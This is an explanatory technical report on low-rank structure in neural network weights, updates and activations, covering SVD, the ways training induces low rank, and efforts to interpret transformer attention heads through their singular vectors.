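# Low-rank structure as a route to understanding neural networks

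## Rank, singular vectors and the proposal

A large matrix in a neural network has low-rank structure when most of its effect is concentrated in a few directions. A matrix with a thousand rows and columns has a million entries, but if nearly everything it does happens along ten directions, about twenty thousand numbers describe it almost as well. Researchers have found this structure in several parts of trained networks and have mostly used it to train and run models with fewer computing resources. It has also raised hopes in interpretability, the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs, because a person can examine ten directions one at a time but not a million entries.

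### Activations, weights and the residual stream

Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers from its input. This list is called an activation, and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. A weight matrix W turns one activation x into another, Wx. The network then usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative entries with zero, before multiplying by the next matrix. Training adjusts the entries of these matrices until the outputs are good, but does nothing to make the entries easy to interpret.

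Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this vector, the residual stream, as the channel through which all layers communicate. Each layer applies a matrix to it, computes something from the result, and adds the output back in. Attention layers move information from one token to another. The other layers are small networks called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, which work on each token separately. The residual stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

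The architecture does not give individual coordinates of the residual stream any meaning. Rotating the whole space, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So the 300th coordinate need not represent anything, and an analyst has to find meaningful directions some other way.

### Inside an attention head

An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. For each token, a head multiplies the residual stream by three matrices to get three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the table of these weights is the attention map, A. The head then adds up the value vectors using these weights and multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix, which returns it to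 the length of the residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues point out that the four matrices only ever act in two pairs:

W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K  and  W_OV = W_O W_V

Up to a constant scaling, the score between tokens i and j is x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, and the head's output at token i is the sum over j of A_ij W_OV x_j. The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues found heads in their small models that partly specialise in names the tokenizer has split in two. The QK matrix of such a head makes the fragment "R" attend back to an earlier "Ralph", and the OV matrix then raises the probability that "alph" comes next.

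A typical model in that paper has 12 heads with vectors of length 64, and a residual stream of length 768. The QK matrix of one head therefore has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, but everything it processes passes through a bottleneck 64 numbers wide.

### Rank and the singular value decomposition

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it acts on. A rank-one matrix has the form uvᵀ. It measures how far the input points along v and outputs u multiplied by that amount, which is usually shortened to "it reads v and writes u." A matrix of rank r is a sum of r rank-one matrices and cannot be written as a sum of fewer. The QK matrix above has rank at most 64 because its designers gave it a 64-number bottleneck. This limit holds before training as well as after, so finding it in a model is not evidence of what the model learned.

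There are endless ways to write a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. The singular value decomposition, or SVD, picks out one in which the pieces don't overlap:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The input directions v₁, v₂, … have length one and stand at right angles to each other, and so do the output directions u₁, u₂, …. These are the singular vectors. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … say how much the matrix stretches each direction: an input of length one along v₂ comes out along u₂ with length σ₂. Every matrix has such a decomposition, and if one rotates the space the singular vectors rotate with it. That makes them a natural candidate for the residual stream, where coordinates are arbitrary. (When two singular values are equal the decomposition fixes only the plane that their vectors span, so the individual vectors in it are arbitrary too.)

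To approximate W by a matrix of rank r, one keeps the r pieces with the largest singular values and drops the rest. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no other matrix of rank r is closer to W when the squared size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. That sum equals the sum of the squared singular values, so the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. Erhard Schmidt had a version of the result in 1907, Carl Eckart and Gale Young published theirs in 1936, and Leon Mirsky extended it in 1960 to every measure of matrix size that rotations don't change.

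Trained matrices rarely have singular values of exactly zero, so in practice people use an effective rank, such as the number of singular values above some cutoff. This number depends on the cutoff chosen, so a matrix with singular values 10, 5 and 0.5 has effective rank two if the cutoff is 1 and three if it is 0.1.

### A small error in the weights, a large one in the output

The theorem doesn't account for which inputs the matrix receives. The matrix above has a squared size of 100 + 25 + 0.25 = 125.25. Dropping the third piece removes 0.25, or 0.2% of the total, so the approximation is excellent by the Eckart–Young standard. But the original matrix turns an activation of length 100 along v₃ into an output of length 50, while the reduced matrix turns it into zero.

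The theorem measures the distance between matrices without taking the inputs into account. The average squared error in the output is the sum, over the dropped pieces, of σᵢ² times the average of (vᵢ·x)², the squared extent of the inputs along vᵢ. If the inputs spread equally in all directions, the two measures agree. But suppose the average of (vᵢ·x)² is 1 along the first two directions and 10,000 along the third. The three pieces then contribute 100, 25 and 2,500 to the average squared output, so the third piece, which looked negligible, accounts for 95% of it. Conversely, a piece with a large singular value contributes nothing if no activation has a component along its direction. An error in one layer's output also may or may not change the network's prediction, depending on the later layers.

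Something like this occurs in real models. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared the singular vectors of weight matrices in three language models, BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B, with the principal axes of the activations that enter those matrices. In one MLP matrix of BERT, the overlap was high (above 0.5, in a space of 768 dimensions) for the largest and smallest singular values, and much lower in between. A high overlap shows that a singular vector lines up with some axis of the data, but not that the axis matters. Staats and colleagues found stronger evidence by removing groups of singular values from BERT and Pythia. Performance fell most for the groups whose values differed from what a random matrix would have, and in some matrices those included the small ones. The small values could look unimportant before fine-tuning, the further training that adapts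 a model to a task, but removing them after it did serious damage. The pattern varies by matrix, and the output matrices of the attention layers showed neither unusual singular values nor any notable overlap.

### The proposal

Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2025) propose in *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* that low rank could help people understand models. The survey appeared in March 2025 and was revised in February 2026. Nearly all of it covers other topics: why gradient descent favours low-rank solutions, how low-rank adapters (LoRA) make fine-tuning more efficient, and how randomly masking activations during training affects their rank. Interpretability comes up in a paragraph of the closing section on open questions. There they write that low-rank structure "could offer simpler and more human-understandable explanations" of what complex models learn, and they name diffusion models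 (which generate images by removing noise) and large language models. They suggest, for example, studying how low rank interacts with neural collapse, a late-training state in which a classifier's activations shrink to one point per class. In the same paragraph they note that attention maps in language models are often low-rank, but they relate this only to efficiency, not to explanation.

The survey suggests this as a topic for research. It includes no experiment in which someone works out what a direction does, and it gives no procedure for doing so.

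Elhage and colleagues already had this hope in 2021, when they multiplied out the OV matrix of a single head into a table of how every token affects every other. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has some 2.5 billion entries. They wrote that they were optimistic about finding the right matrix decomposition to summarise it, but didn't yet have one. In 2025 a research update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability site, described an attempt to replace an attention layer with a wider one, using training that pushed the new layer's QK and OV matrices towards low rank. The researchers defined a simple head as one with low rank, and they reported some interpretable heads.

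By then, other specialists had become less enthusiastic about SVD. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) count it among methods that no longer dominate the analysis of language models. The main reason is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions, because SVD cannot return more directions than the space has dimensions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) acknowledges that earlier researchers found interpretable structure by applying SVD to weights, but points out that the method handles one layer at a time, while a mechanism may span several. Balzano and colleagues are therefore recommending a tool that interpretability researchers have already tried and partly set aside. Their case depends on how much of a model's structure lies within single layers and is not in superposition.

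### Four things that can be low-rank

"The network is low-rank" can mean several things, and the survey applies the term to weights, adapters, gradients and activations. Gradients and adapters both describe changes to weights, so they share a row in the table below. Attention maps need a separate row.

| Object | Rows and columns | What low rank would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Weight matrix | Output and input dimensions | The layer responds to few input directions |
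| Weight update, gradient or adapter | Output and input dimensions | Training changes the layer along few directions |
| Activations, side by side | Dimensions and inputs | The inputs occupy few directions at that layer |
| Attention map | Tokens and tokens | The tokens share a few patterns of attention |

Low rank in one of these is little evidence of low rank in the others. Adding a rank-four update to a full-rank matrix generally leaves a full-rank matrix. Balzano and colleagues show small image classifiers in which training changed only a few singular values by much, which can happen even when the weights are not low-rank. *SMoA* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method, describes the weights of pretrained transformers as "long-tailed and numerically near full-rank", meaning that the singular values decline slowly and most stay well above zero. It bases this on the measurements by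 Staats and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Staats and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Yu and Wu in which transformer activations were often low-rank but the weight matrices were not.

Attention maps are a special case because, after softmax, a head with a low-rank QK matrix can have a full-rank attention map. For example, if n tokens are evenly spaced around a circle and the score of each pair is a large multiple of the cosine of the angle between them, the table of scores has rank two, since a point on a circle has two coordinates. After softmax, each token puts nearly all its weight on itself, so the attention map is close to the identity matrix, which has rank n.

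### Three tests for an explanation

The word "feature" is ambiguous in this literature. Balzano and colleagues use it for all of a layer's activations. Interpretability researchers usually mean a property of the input that the model represents and uses, such as "this text is in French", and they often take it to correspond to a direction in activation space. This report uses the second meaning, although Sharkey and colleagues concede that nobody has a satisfying formal definition. In the first sense, "the features are low-rank" means that the activations occupy few dimensions. With superposition, those dimensions may still represent many features in the second sense.

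An explanation drawn from low-rank structure has to pass three tests:

- Readability: can a person say what each direction does?
- Faithfulness: does the reduced model behave like the original?
- Validity on new inputs: does it still do so on kinds of input that played no part in the reduction?

Researchers measure faithfulness by replacing part of the running model with its simplified version and comparing the results, for instance by checking how often the original and simplified models make the same prediction or how much worse the simplified one predicts text. A method can score well on readability but poorly on faithfulness. Sharkey and colleagues report such a case with a sparse autoencoder, a second model trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. When researchers routed GPT-4's activations through a dictionary of 16 million entries,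 GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into decomposing it, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. A low-rank approximation is a decomposition, and the best one in the sense of Eckart–Young, but it doesn't describe the parts or guarantee that anyone could. Suppose a layer detects two features, "French" and "formal", along two input directions of length one that stand 60 degrees apart, and sends each to a separate output. The matrix is a sum of two readable rank-one pieces, one for each feature. SVD has to return directions at right angles, so it instead finds one piece that responds to the sum of the two directions, with singular value 1.22, and another that responds to their difference, with singular value 0.71. Together they reproduce the matrix exactly,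 but neither is the French detector or the formality detector. Dropping the weaker piece keeps 75% of the squared Frobenius norm, but the resulting matrix responds in the same way to a purely French input and a purely formal one.

A reduced model can also match the original only on familiar inputs. For *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten deep. They computed an SVD of the second layer's keys and queries on a sample of training sequences and projected both onto the strongest singular vectors. With four dimensions, the reduced model matched the original's predictions almost 100% of the time on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On patterns that had not,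 the original was still nearly perfect but the reduced model's predictions differed considerably, so an analyst who studied only the four dimensions would have underestimated how well the original generalizes.

The likely reason is that SVD ranks directions by strength, and a weak feature can still be necessary. Friedman and colleagues found that the reduced keys and queries kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket sits at an odd or an even depth, but lost finer distinctions that the harder cases required. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) isolates the effect in a small network that computes one easy feature and one hard one. Keeping the two strongest principal components of its activations (the directions of greatest variance, found by an SVD of the centred activations) preserves the easy feature perfectly, but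 accuracy on the hard feature stays at chance until at least four are kept.

A simplified model can also overstate how well the original generalises. When Friedman and colleagues made each token in the bracket model attend only to its highest-scoring key, a simplification that uses no data, the result did slightly better than the original on sequences nested more deeply than any in training. Not all unfamiliar inputs reduce agreement between a simplified model and the original. In models trained on Java code, simplifying the keys and queries of single heads hurt agreement more on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but nesting the Java more deeply than in the training examples made no visible difference. All of these models were small, and the experiments simplified one component at a time.

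## How training produces low rank, and how low it gets

The usual training objective has no term for rank. It rewards good predictions and often penalizes large weights, but several mechanisms still push matrices towards low rank. Researchers have proved some of these for general networks and others only for linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their layers. How low the rank gets in a trained transformer has to be measured, and the answer depends on whether one measures the weights, the change in the weights during training, or the activations.

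### Weight decay on a product of two matrices

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which has much the same effect as penalising the sum of the squared weights. On a single matrix this does not lower the rank. Suppose a layer W should match a target matrix Φ with singular values 5, 2 and 0.3, and training minimises

½‖W − Φ‖² + (λ/2)‖W‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries and λ = 0.5. The best W is Φ divided by 1.5, with singular values 3.33, 1.33 and 0.2. All three shrink by the same factor and none reaches zero.

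The outcome is different if the layer is a product of two matrices, W = ABᵀ, and the penalty falls on A and B separately:

½‖ABᵀ − Φ‖² + (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

To produce a singular value s, A and B can each supply a factor of √s. The penalty is then (λ/2)(s + s) = λs, which is proportional to s rather than s². The smallest possible penalty for the whole product is therefore λ times the sum of its singular values, which is called the nuclear norm. Each s can then be chosen separately to minimise ½(s − σ)² + λs, where σ is the target's singular value and s cannot be negative. The solution, called soft-thresholding, is σ − λ, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.5, the values 5, 2 and 0.3 become 4.5, 1.5 and 0, so the rank drops from three to two. Small values are removed because the gradient of a linear penalty stays constant as a value approaches zero, while the gradient of a squared penalty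 shrinks to zero.

Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, extend the argument to any differentiable loss L(ABᵀ). The penalty ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) is at least the nuclear norm of ABᵀ, with equality when AᵀA = BᵀB. This condition holds at every stationary point of training, where GB = −λA and GᵀA = −λB, with G the gradient of L with respect to the product. Multiplying the first equation by Aᵀ gives AᵀGB = −λAᵀA, and transposing the second and multiplying by B gives AᵀGB = −λBᵀB, so AᵀA = BᵀB. Kobayashi and colleagues also prove that the two penalties have matching local minima, up to the rank limit imposed by the widths of A and B. If the weights stay bounded, the gap between the penalties shrinks exponentially under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so the pressure towards low rank can begin long before training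 converges.

The effect is stronger when the product has more than two matrices. Balzano and colleagues show that with L matrices, the penalty on each singular value grows as its 2/L power, which penalizes small values even more heavily relative to large ones.

### Weight decay in attention layers

An attention head has this structure because the model's output depends on the head's four matrices only through the QK and OV products, while weight decay acts on each matrix separately. Decay therefore works like a nuclear-norm penalty on the QK and OV matrices. The softmax does not affect this result, since the loss can be any differentiable function of the products. The argument does not apply to the two matrices of an MLP, because there is a nonlinear function between them.

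Most large models use AdamW, an optimiser that applies the decay separately from the gradient step. The equivalence holds for AdamW only under simplifying assumptions, so Kobayashi and colleagues tested it. They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. In language models with 125 million parameters, they varied the decay in the attention layers and kept it fixed elsewhere. More decay gave lower rank in both products, and a decay of 0.1, the value used for GPT-3 and Llama 2, lowered it noticeably compared with no decay. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, behaved the same way.

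The lower rank made little difference to performance. With MLP decay at 0.1, perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) was 11.72 without attention decay, 11.67 with attention decay at 0.1, and 11.70 at 0.25. Raising attention decay from 0.1 to 0.25 increased perplexity by at most 0.12, but it did so at every MLP setting, which suggests that too much attention decay does some harm.

Kobayashi and colleagues also examined the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The balance condition nearly held, and the two penalties almost coincided across its heads. This is good evidence that the low-rank pressure operates in a large production model, but it does not show how low the rank became.

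Weight decay also favors low rank in a way that does not require a product of matrices. In *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022) start from the fact that one training example changes a fully connected layer by a matrix of rank one, so a batch of B examples changes it by a matrix of rank at most B. Decay shrinks each update at every later step, so the current weights consist mainly of recent updates, and the last n updates together have rank at most nB. The proof covers many kinds of nonlinear network, but Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose. For a layer 10,000 units wide, with batches of six, a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.008, it guarantees only that some matrix of rank about 7,100 lies within 30% of the weights. In a transformer, every token adds its own rank-one piece, which loosens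 the bound further.

Galanti and colleagues found that smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all lowered the rank in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. Without weight decay, batch size had little effect on the rank.

### Gradient descent in a small subspace

Learning can also stay within a few directions when there is no weight decay. The clearest proof concerns deep linear networks, which compute W_L⋯W₂W₁x. Such a network can represent only what a single matrix can, but its layers interact during training much as those of real networks do.

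Balzano and colleagues present a theorem about a deep linear network that learns a d × d target of low rank r. Each layer starts as a scaled orthogonal matrix, so all its singular values are equal. The first gradient for each layer is then a multiple of the layer minus a matrix of rank r. That rank-r matrix has only r input directions and r output directions, so at least d − 2r of the layer's pairs of singular vectors can be chosen orthogonal to all of them. Those pairs keep their directions throughout training, and their singular values stay equal. In an example with d = 30 and r = 3, six singular values evolve individually and the other 24 change together.

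The other 24 do not necessarily disappear. Weight decay drives them towards zero, and small initial weights make them negligible from the start. Without either, the trained matrix can have full rank even though the network learned along only six directions.

*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) studies how far a transformer's weights move from their initial values, and in how many directions. The proof assumes that the attention matrices are diagonal and start very small. Each diagonal entry of a QK or OV product is then a product uv of two small numbers, and the gradient of each number is proportional to the other. Both grow exponentially from near zero, so the entry that reduces the loss fastest becomes noticeable while the rest are still negligible. The loss stays flat until an entry emerges, drops sharply, and then levels off until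 the next one does. The rank rises by at most one at each stage.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues then trained vision and language transformers without these restrictions. The change in the weights still had low rank, and its rank grew gradually. *InRank* (2023) reports low-rank cumulative updates in a broad range of architectures and finds that in GPT models most of the increase in rank comes early in training. Low-rank adapters impose the same structure on fine-tuning.

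### Dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step and scales up the rest to compensate. Take a linear network with one hidden layer, W₂W₁x, a squared-error loss, and a probability p of dropping each hidden unit. The random zeros leave the average output unchanged but make it noisy. The expected loss is the ordinary loss plus the variance of this noise:

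p/(1 − p) × Σᵢ (squared size of unit i's contribution to the outputs)

At a dropout rate of 60%, the factor in front of the sum is 1.5. Balzano and colleagues explain that if the network is wide enough and splits its computation among the hidden units in the way that minimizes this sum, the sum becomes a penalty on the squared nuclear norm of the outputs. Dropout therefore favours low-rank outputs, though this result concerns activations rather than weights.

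Other researchers have extended the proof to deep linear networks and to dropout in the final layer of a nonlinear network. For other cases, the evidence is only experimental. Balzano and colleagues trained a ResNet on small photographs and found that higher dropout rates lowered the rank of the activations in both the first and last layers.

### What carries over to nonlinear networks

Balzano and colleagues acknowledge that almost all the theory of how low rank emerges is limited to deep linear networks. The subspace theorem and most of the theory of dropout cover only these networks. The nuclear-norm result for attention and the bound by Galanti and colleagues apply to nonlinear networks, but neither predicts a particular small rank.

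Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, tested a common assumption of the linear theory, that the output singular vectors of one layer line up with the input singular vectors of the next. Each chain of aligned directions can then grow independently, and the strongest chains grow fastest. They followed four networks through training: an image classifier, an image-generating diffusion model, a speech recogniser and a language model. In all four, the layers started out unaligned, and only weak alignment developed later, among the strongest directions. Very strong weight decay strengthened this alignment in the language model but not in the other three.

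Yunis and colleagues nevertheless found that effective rank fell during training in nearly every matrix, and fell further with more weight decay. They measured it by the entropy of the singular values, scaled to sum to one. The linear theory predicts this trend correctly, but the mechanism in real networks may be different.

### Low-rank activations, nearly full-rank weights

Effective rank can fall during training and still be high at the end, because this entropy measure falls whenever the singular values become more unequal, even if none comes close to zero. Yunis and colleagues also removed the weaker half of the singular values from every matrix except those in the final layer, and the networks performed almost as well as before. This is strong evidence that the large values matter more overall, though Staats and colleagues found that some small ones matter too. But removing half the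 directions from a matrix 768 wide still leaves 384, far more than anyone would want to interpret by hand.

Yu and Wu (2023), in *Compressing Transformers*, compared the rank of weights with that of activations. They passed the ImageNet validation images through DeiT-B, a vision transformer with 12 blocks, and recorded the inputs and outputs of two layers in each block. They then counted the directions that hold 90% of the "energy" in the inputs, outputs and weights. The outputs needed the smallest share of directions, while the weights were nearly full-rank.

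A matrix's outputs can be closer to low rank than either its inputs or the matrix itself, because the matrix may stretch most the direction in which the inputs already vary most. Suppose the inputs have variance 9 along one direction and 1 along another, and the matrix stretches these directions by factors of 3 and 1. The output variances are then 81 and 1. The first direction holds 90% of the input variance and 90% of the matrix's squared size, but about 99% of the output variance.

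Yu and Wu used this by compressing the outputs. With 2,000 unlabelled images, they removed a third of DeiT-B's parameters and lost 0.23% of accuracy. *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports that mainstream large language models also combine high-rank weights with low-rank activations.

*Revealing the Utilized Rank of Subspaces of Learning in Neural Networks* (Garg, Koguchi and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of each weight matrix a network uses on its data. The paper first counts the singular values needed to hold 99.99% of a matrix's squared size. By this measure, the layers of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 had on average 94% of the maximum possible rank. The researchers then projected each matrix onto the directions that its inputs and outputs occupy, and searched for the fewest directions that lowered accuracy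 by at most 0.1% per projection. The average fell to 35%, and in the larger ViT-L/16 it fell from 81% to 20%. After fine-tuning, the reduced ViT-B/16 was 80.7% accurate, against 80.9% for the original. Fine-tuning is reasonable for compression, but it makes the result less useful for explaining the original network, because the reduced model is no longer a simplified copy of it.

Rank also depends on the type of data. According to *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (2025), low-rank inputs lead to compressible attention matrices, while the high-rank inputs typical of text and images lead to incompressible ones. The paper's compression method cut the memory use of Chronos, a forecasting model, by 81.4% without loss of performance. Compression results for time-series models are therefore a poor guide to the rank of a language model's matrices.

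### A low-dimensional path through full-rank matrices

Two results on small networks that learn modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders, as on a clock face) seem to conflict. Such networks often "grok", meaning that they memorise the training examples and much later abruptly begin to answer new ones correctly. Yunis and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition and found that all its weight matrices became low-rank just as it began to generalise. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Xu, 2026) reports matrices that resist low-rank approximation.

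Xu trained 15 transformers, covering three sizes from 0.3 to 2.2 million parameters and five strengths of weight decay. Each model learned three tasks at once, computing x + y, xy and x² + y², all modulo 97. Xu saved the weights at intervals, treated each saved copy as one vector covering all the matrices, and found the principal components of the path from the initial weights. Two to six of these directions were enough to rebuild a model with 95% of the original's accuracy. Xu then decomposed the final change in the weights without using the path. The output layers and token embeddings kept their trained values in these tests.

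| What the rebuilt model keeps | Accuracy across the 15 models |
|---|---|
| The full trained weights | 98–100% |
| Five directions of the training path | 93–99% |
| The 64 strongest singular directions of each matrix's change | 3–87% |
| Half the components of a joint SVD of all the changes | 1–11% |

In the smaller models, whose activations have 128 dimensions, accuracy recovered only with 80 to 100 singular directions per matrix. Fifty directions captured about 88% of the squared size of the change but left accuracy near chance. Xu uses the term "holographic encoding" for this pattern, in which learning follows a few directions overall but changes each matrix along nearly all of its singular directions.

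The two halves of the result are compatible because a direction of the training path is a list of simultaneous changes to every entry of every matrix, rather than a direction within one matrix. If training changed a 128 × 128 matrix only by adding more and more of one fixed matrix D, the path would have a single dimension, but D could have rank 128. A low-dimensional path also doesn't necessarily make the trained model simpler to describe. Moving along the straight line from the initial to the final weights would reproduce the model exactly, but specifying that one direction takes as many numbers as the model has parameters.

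Xu truncated the change in each matrix, not the matrix itself, so the experiment also doesn't show that the *final* matrices have full rank. The initial weights are random and full-rank, and weight decay erases them. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1.0, AdamW normally multiplies them by 0.999 at every step, which leaves less than a billionth of them after the smallest model's 25,000 steps. The change must therefore cancel the whole random starting matrix, which takes full rank even if the final matrix has rank five. Truncating the change leaves part of the random matrix in place as noise. Xu's measurements fit this explanation, since about half the singular values hold 90% of the squared size of the change, much as in a random square matrix. The explanation would also reconcile Xu's result with that of Yunis and colleagues, who decomposed the weights themselves. Truncating Xu's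 final weights directly would test it.

Even so, Xu takes the result as a warning against interpreting matrices one at a time, since a mechanism may span several. A low-dimensional training path is no reason to expect a few interpretable directions in any single matrix. Removing any one of the path's first three directions ruined performance on all three tasks, so those directions did not separate the tasks either.

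Directions chosen by their effect on a task worked better. Xu removed ten directions to which the addition loss was most sensitive. Accuracy on addition fell by 10 to 35 percentage points, while the other two tasks stayed within 1% of their original accuracy. The procedure removes directions from the vector of all the weights, although Xu describes the result as separation in activation space. In these models, the gradient of the addition loss across all the matrices is therefore a better guide to the addition mechanism than the largest singular values of one matrix.

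## Reading attention heads through their singular vectors

Within transformers, researchers have had the most success interpreting the singular vectors of attention heads. Much of this work uses GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Each head's QK matrix in this model is a sum of at most 64 rank-one matrices, few enough for a person to examine one at a time.

### One candidate rule per singular pair

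The SVD of a QK matrix splits the attention score between two tokens into a sum:

x_iᵀ W_QK x_j = σ₁(x_i·u₁)(v₁·x_j) + σ₂(x_i·u₂)(v₂·x_j) + …

Token i attends (the query side), and token j is one it may attend to (the key side). A term is large when x_i has a large component along one of the u vectors and x_j has a large component along the matching v. Each pair of singular vectors is therefore a candidate rule that tokens with one property attend to tokens with another. For example, if u₅ represented pronouns and v₅ represented women's names, the fifth term would make pronouns attend to women's names.

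A term is also positive when both components are negative, so each pair gives a second rule for the opposite directions. Softmax depends only on differences between the keys' scores, so even a large term has no effect if it adds the same amount to every key's score.

The OV matrix splits in the same way. Each piece reads one direction from the attended token and writes another into the residual stream. The model's unembedding matrix turns the final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, so multiplying the written direction by this matrix shows which tokens the piece favours. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which give 9,216 QK pieces and the same number of OV pieces.

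Individual singular vectors are trustworthy only if their singular values are well separated. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix with 10 and 9.9 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular vectors along the two axes. Changing both zeros to 0.1 alters the matrix by 1% of its size but turns the singular vectors by 32 degrees. With 10 and 5 on the diagonal, the same change turns them by about one degree. If a head has two rules of nearly equal strength, SVD may return two mixtures of them.

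### From word lists to signals between heads

In 2022 interpretability researchers began reading the singular vectors of OV and MLP matrices in GPT-2 models as lists of words. In one late head of GPT-2 Medium, one direction favoured words about writing, another favoured words about recordings, and a third favoured words about journals and newspapers. The strongest direction usually only separated common words from rare ones. Davis Brown reported that the strongest direction in image classifiers was also systematically harder to interpret than the rest. In one network it tended to respond to fur or hair, a texture that many classes share. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) applies the approach to MLP matrices as an alternative to training a sparse autoencoder.

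A word list suggests what a direction writes, but not which later component reads it. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) traced such connections in GPT-2 Small, using the indirect object identification task. The model should complete "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2022) had already identified the main heads involved. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes mover heads, which copy names into the output, attend less to "John".

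Elhage and colleagues proposed measuring how strongly one head feeds another with a composition score, which is the size of the product of the two heads' weight matrices divided by the product of the matrices' sizes. For whole heads in GPT-2 Small, the score was mostly noise, and pairs of heads that do interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues instead computed the score for one rank-one piece at a time. In head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6), an inhibition head, one piece scored five standard deviations above the head's average when paired with mover head 9.9. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant piece, and duplicate-token head 3.0 had two.

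Splitting the head helps because a score for the whole head can hide one strong connection. The squared score of the whole head is the average of its pieces' squared scores, weighted by their squared singular values. If a head has 64 pieces with equal singular values, and 63 of them score 0.1 while one scores 0.5, the whole head scores only 0.12.

A connection in the weights may have little effect when the model runs. To test this, Merullo and colleagues set the singular value of the best-scoring piece to zero and measured how much more mover head 9.9 attended to "Mary" than to the first "John". Removing one piece from one inhibition head generally lowered this difference by 7–14%, though removing one from head 7.3 had little effect. A modest drop is unsurprising because four inhibition heads carry the signal.

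They also replaced the whole output of an inhibition head, 8.10, with a multiple of the single direction that its main piece writes. They tested this on 200 prompts, half of which mentioned the indirect object first. Multiples of one sign turned the mover head's attention away from the first name, and multiples of the opposite sign turned it away from the second, whichever names they were. The direction therefore encodes a position in the sentence, which a list of the words it promotes would not have revealed.

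Steering a model along a direction can mislead, because it may change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. To check for this, the researchers copied the values along the inhibition directions from one prompt into another that differed only minimally. This removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the right name and switched its answer in 35% of cases. These directions, taken from the weights alone, did nearly as well as a direction that other researchers had optimised for this purpose, which reached 111.5% and 45.1%.

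The same directions help explain why GPT-2 Small is bad at recalling items from long lists. In a task that Merullo and colleagues designed, the prompt names several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. They varied the output of the top three inhibition pieces over a three-dimensional grid and recorded which object the mover head attended to. Each list position had its own region of the grid, but at around nine or ten objects the regions became small and fragmented. Moving the activations into a suitable region raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%, and on eight-object lists to about 51%, roughly the unaltered model's accuracy with four. Choosing the region required knowing the position of the right answer, so this is evidence about what the directions control, not a way to repair the model.

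Merullo and colleagues found no comparable signal where an earlier head feeds the *keys* of a later one. They also started from a circuit that others had already mapped, although once they knew one connection, they could recover almost all of the circuit from the weights without running the model.

### When a singular vector matches a feature

None of this explains why training should align a head's singular vectors with features. Singular vectors must be orthogonal to one another, but features in superposition are not all orthogonal. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) studies the problem in a toy model with directly observable features.

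Each token in the toy model is a sum of features, drawn from a set of 20 and weighted by random strengths. Each feature is a direction in a ten-dimensional space. The model is trained to recover the strengths from the sum and to make an attention head follow a target pattern, such as attending when feature A is in the query and feature B is in the key. It learns the features' directions and the head's weights at the same time.

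Without the attention goal, the features settled into ten pairs of opposite directions, one pair per dimension. With it, the QK matrix developed a single large singular value whose vectors matched A and B. Those two features became orthogonal to all the others, which shared the remaining eight dimensions. In a larger version, with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to detect 20 pairs of features, and each pair matched its own pair of singular vectors. The 20 pairs had different target scores. If the scores had been equal, the singular values would have been equal too, and the singular vectors could have been any mixture of the features.

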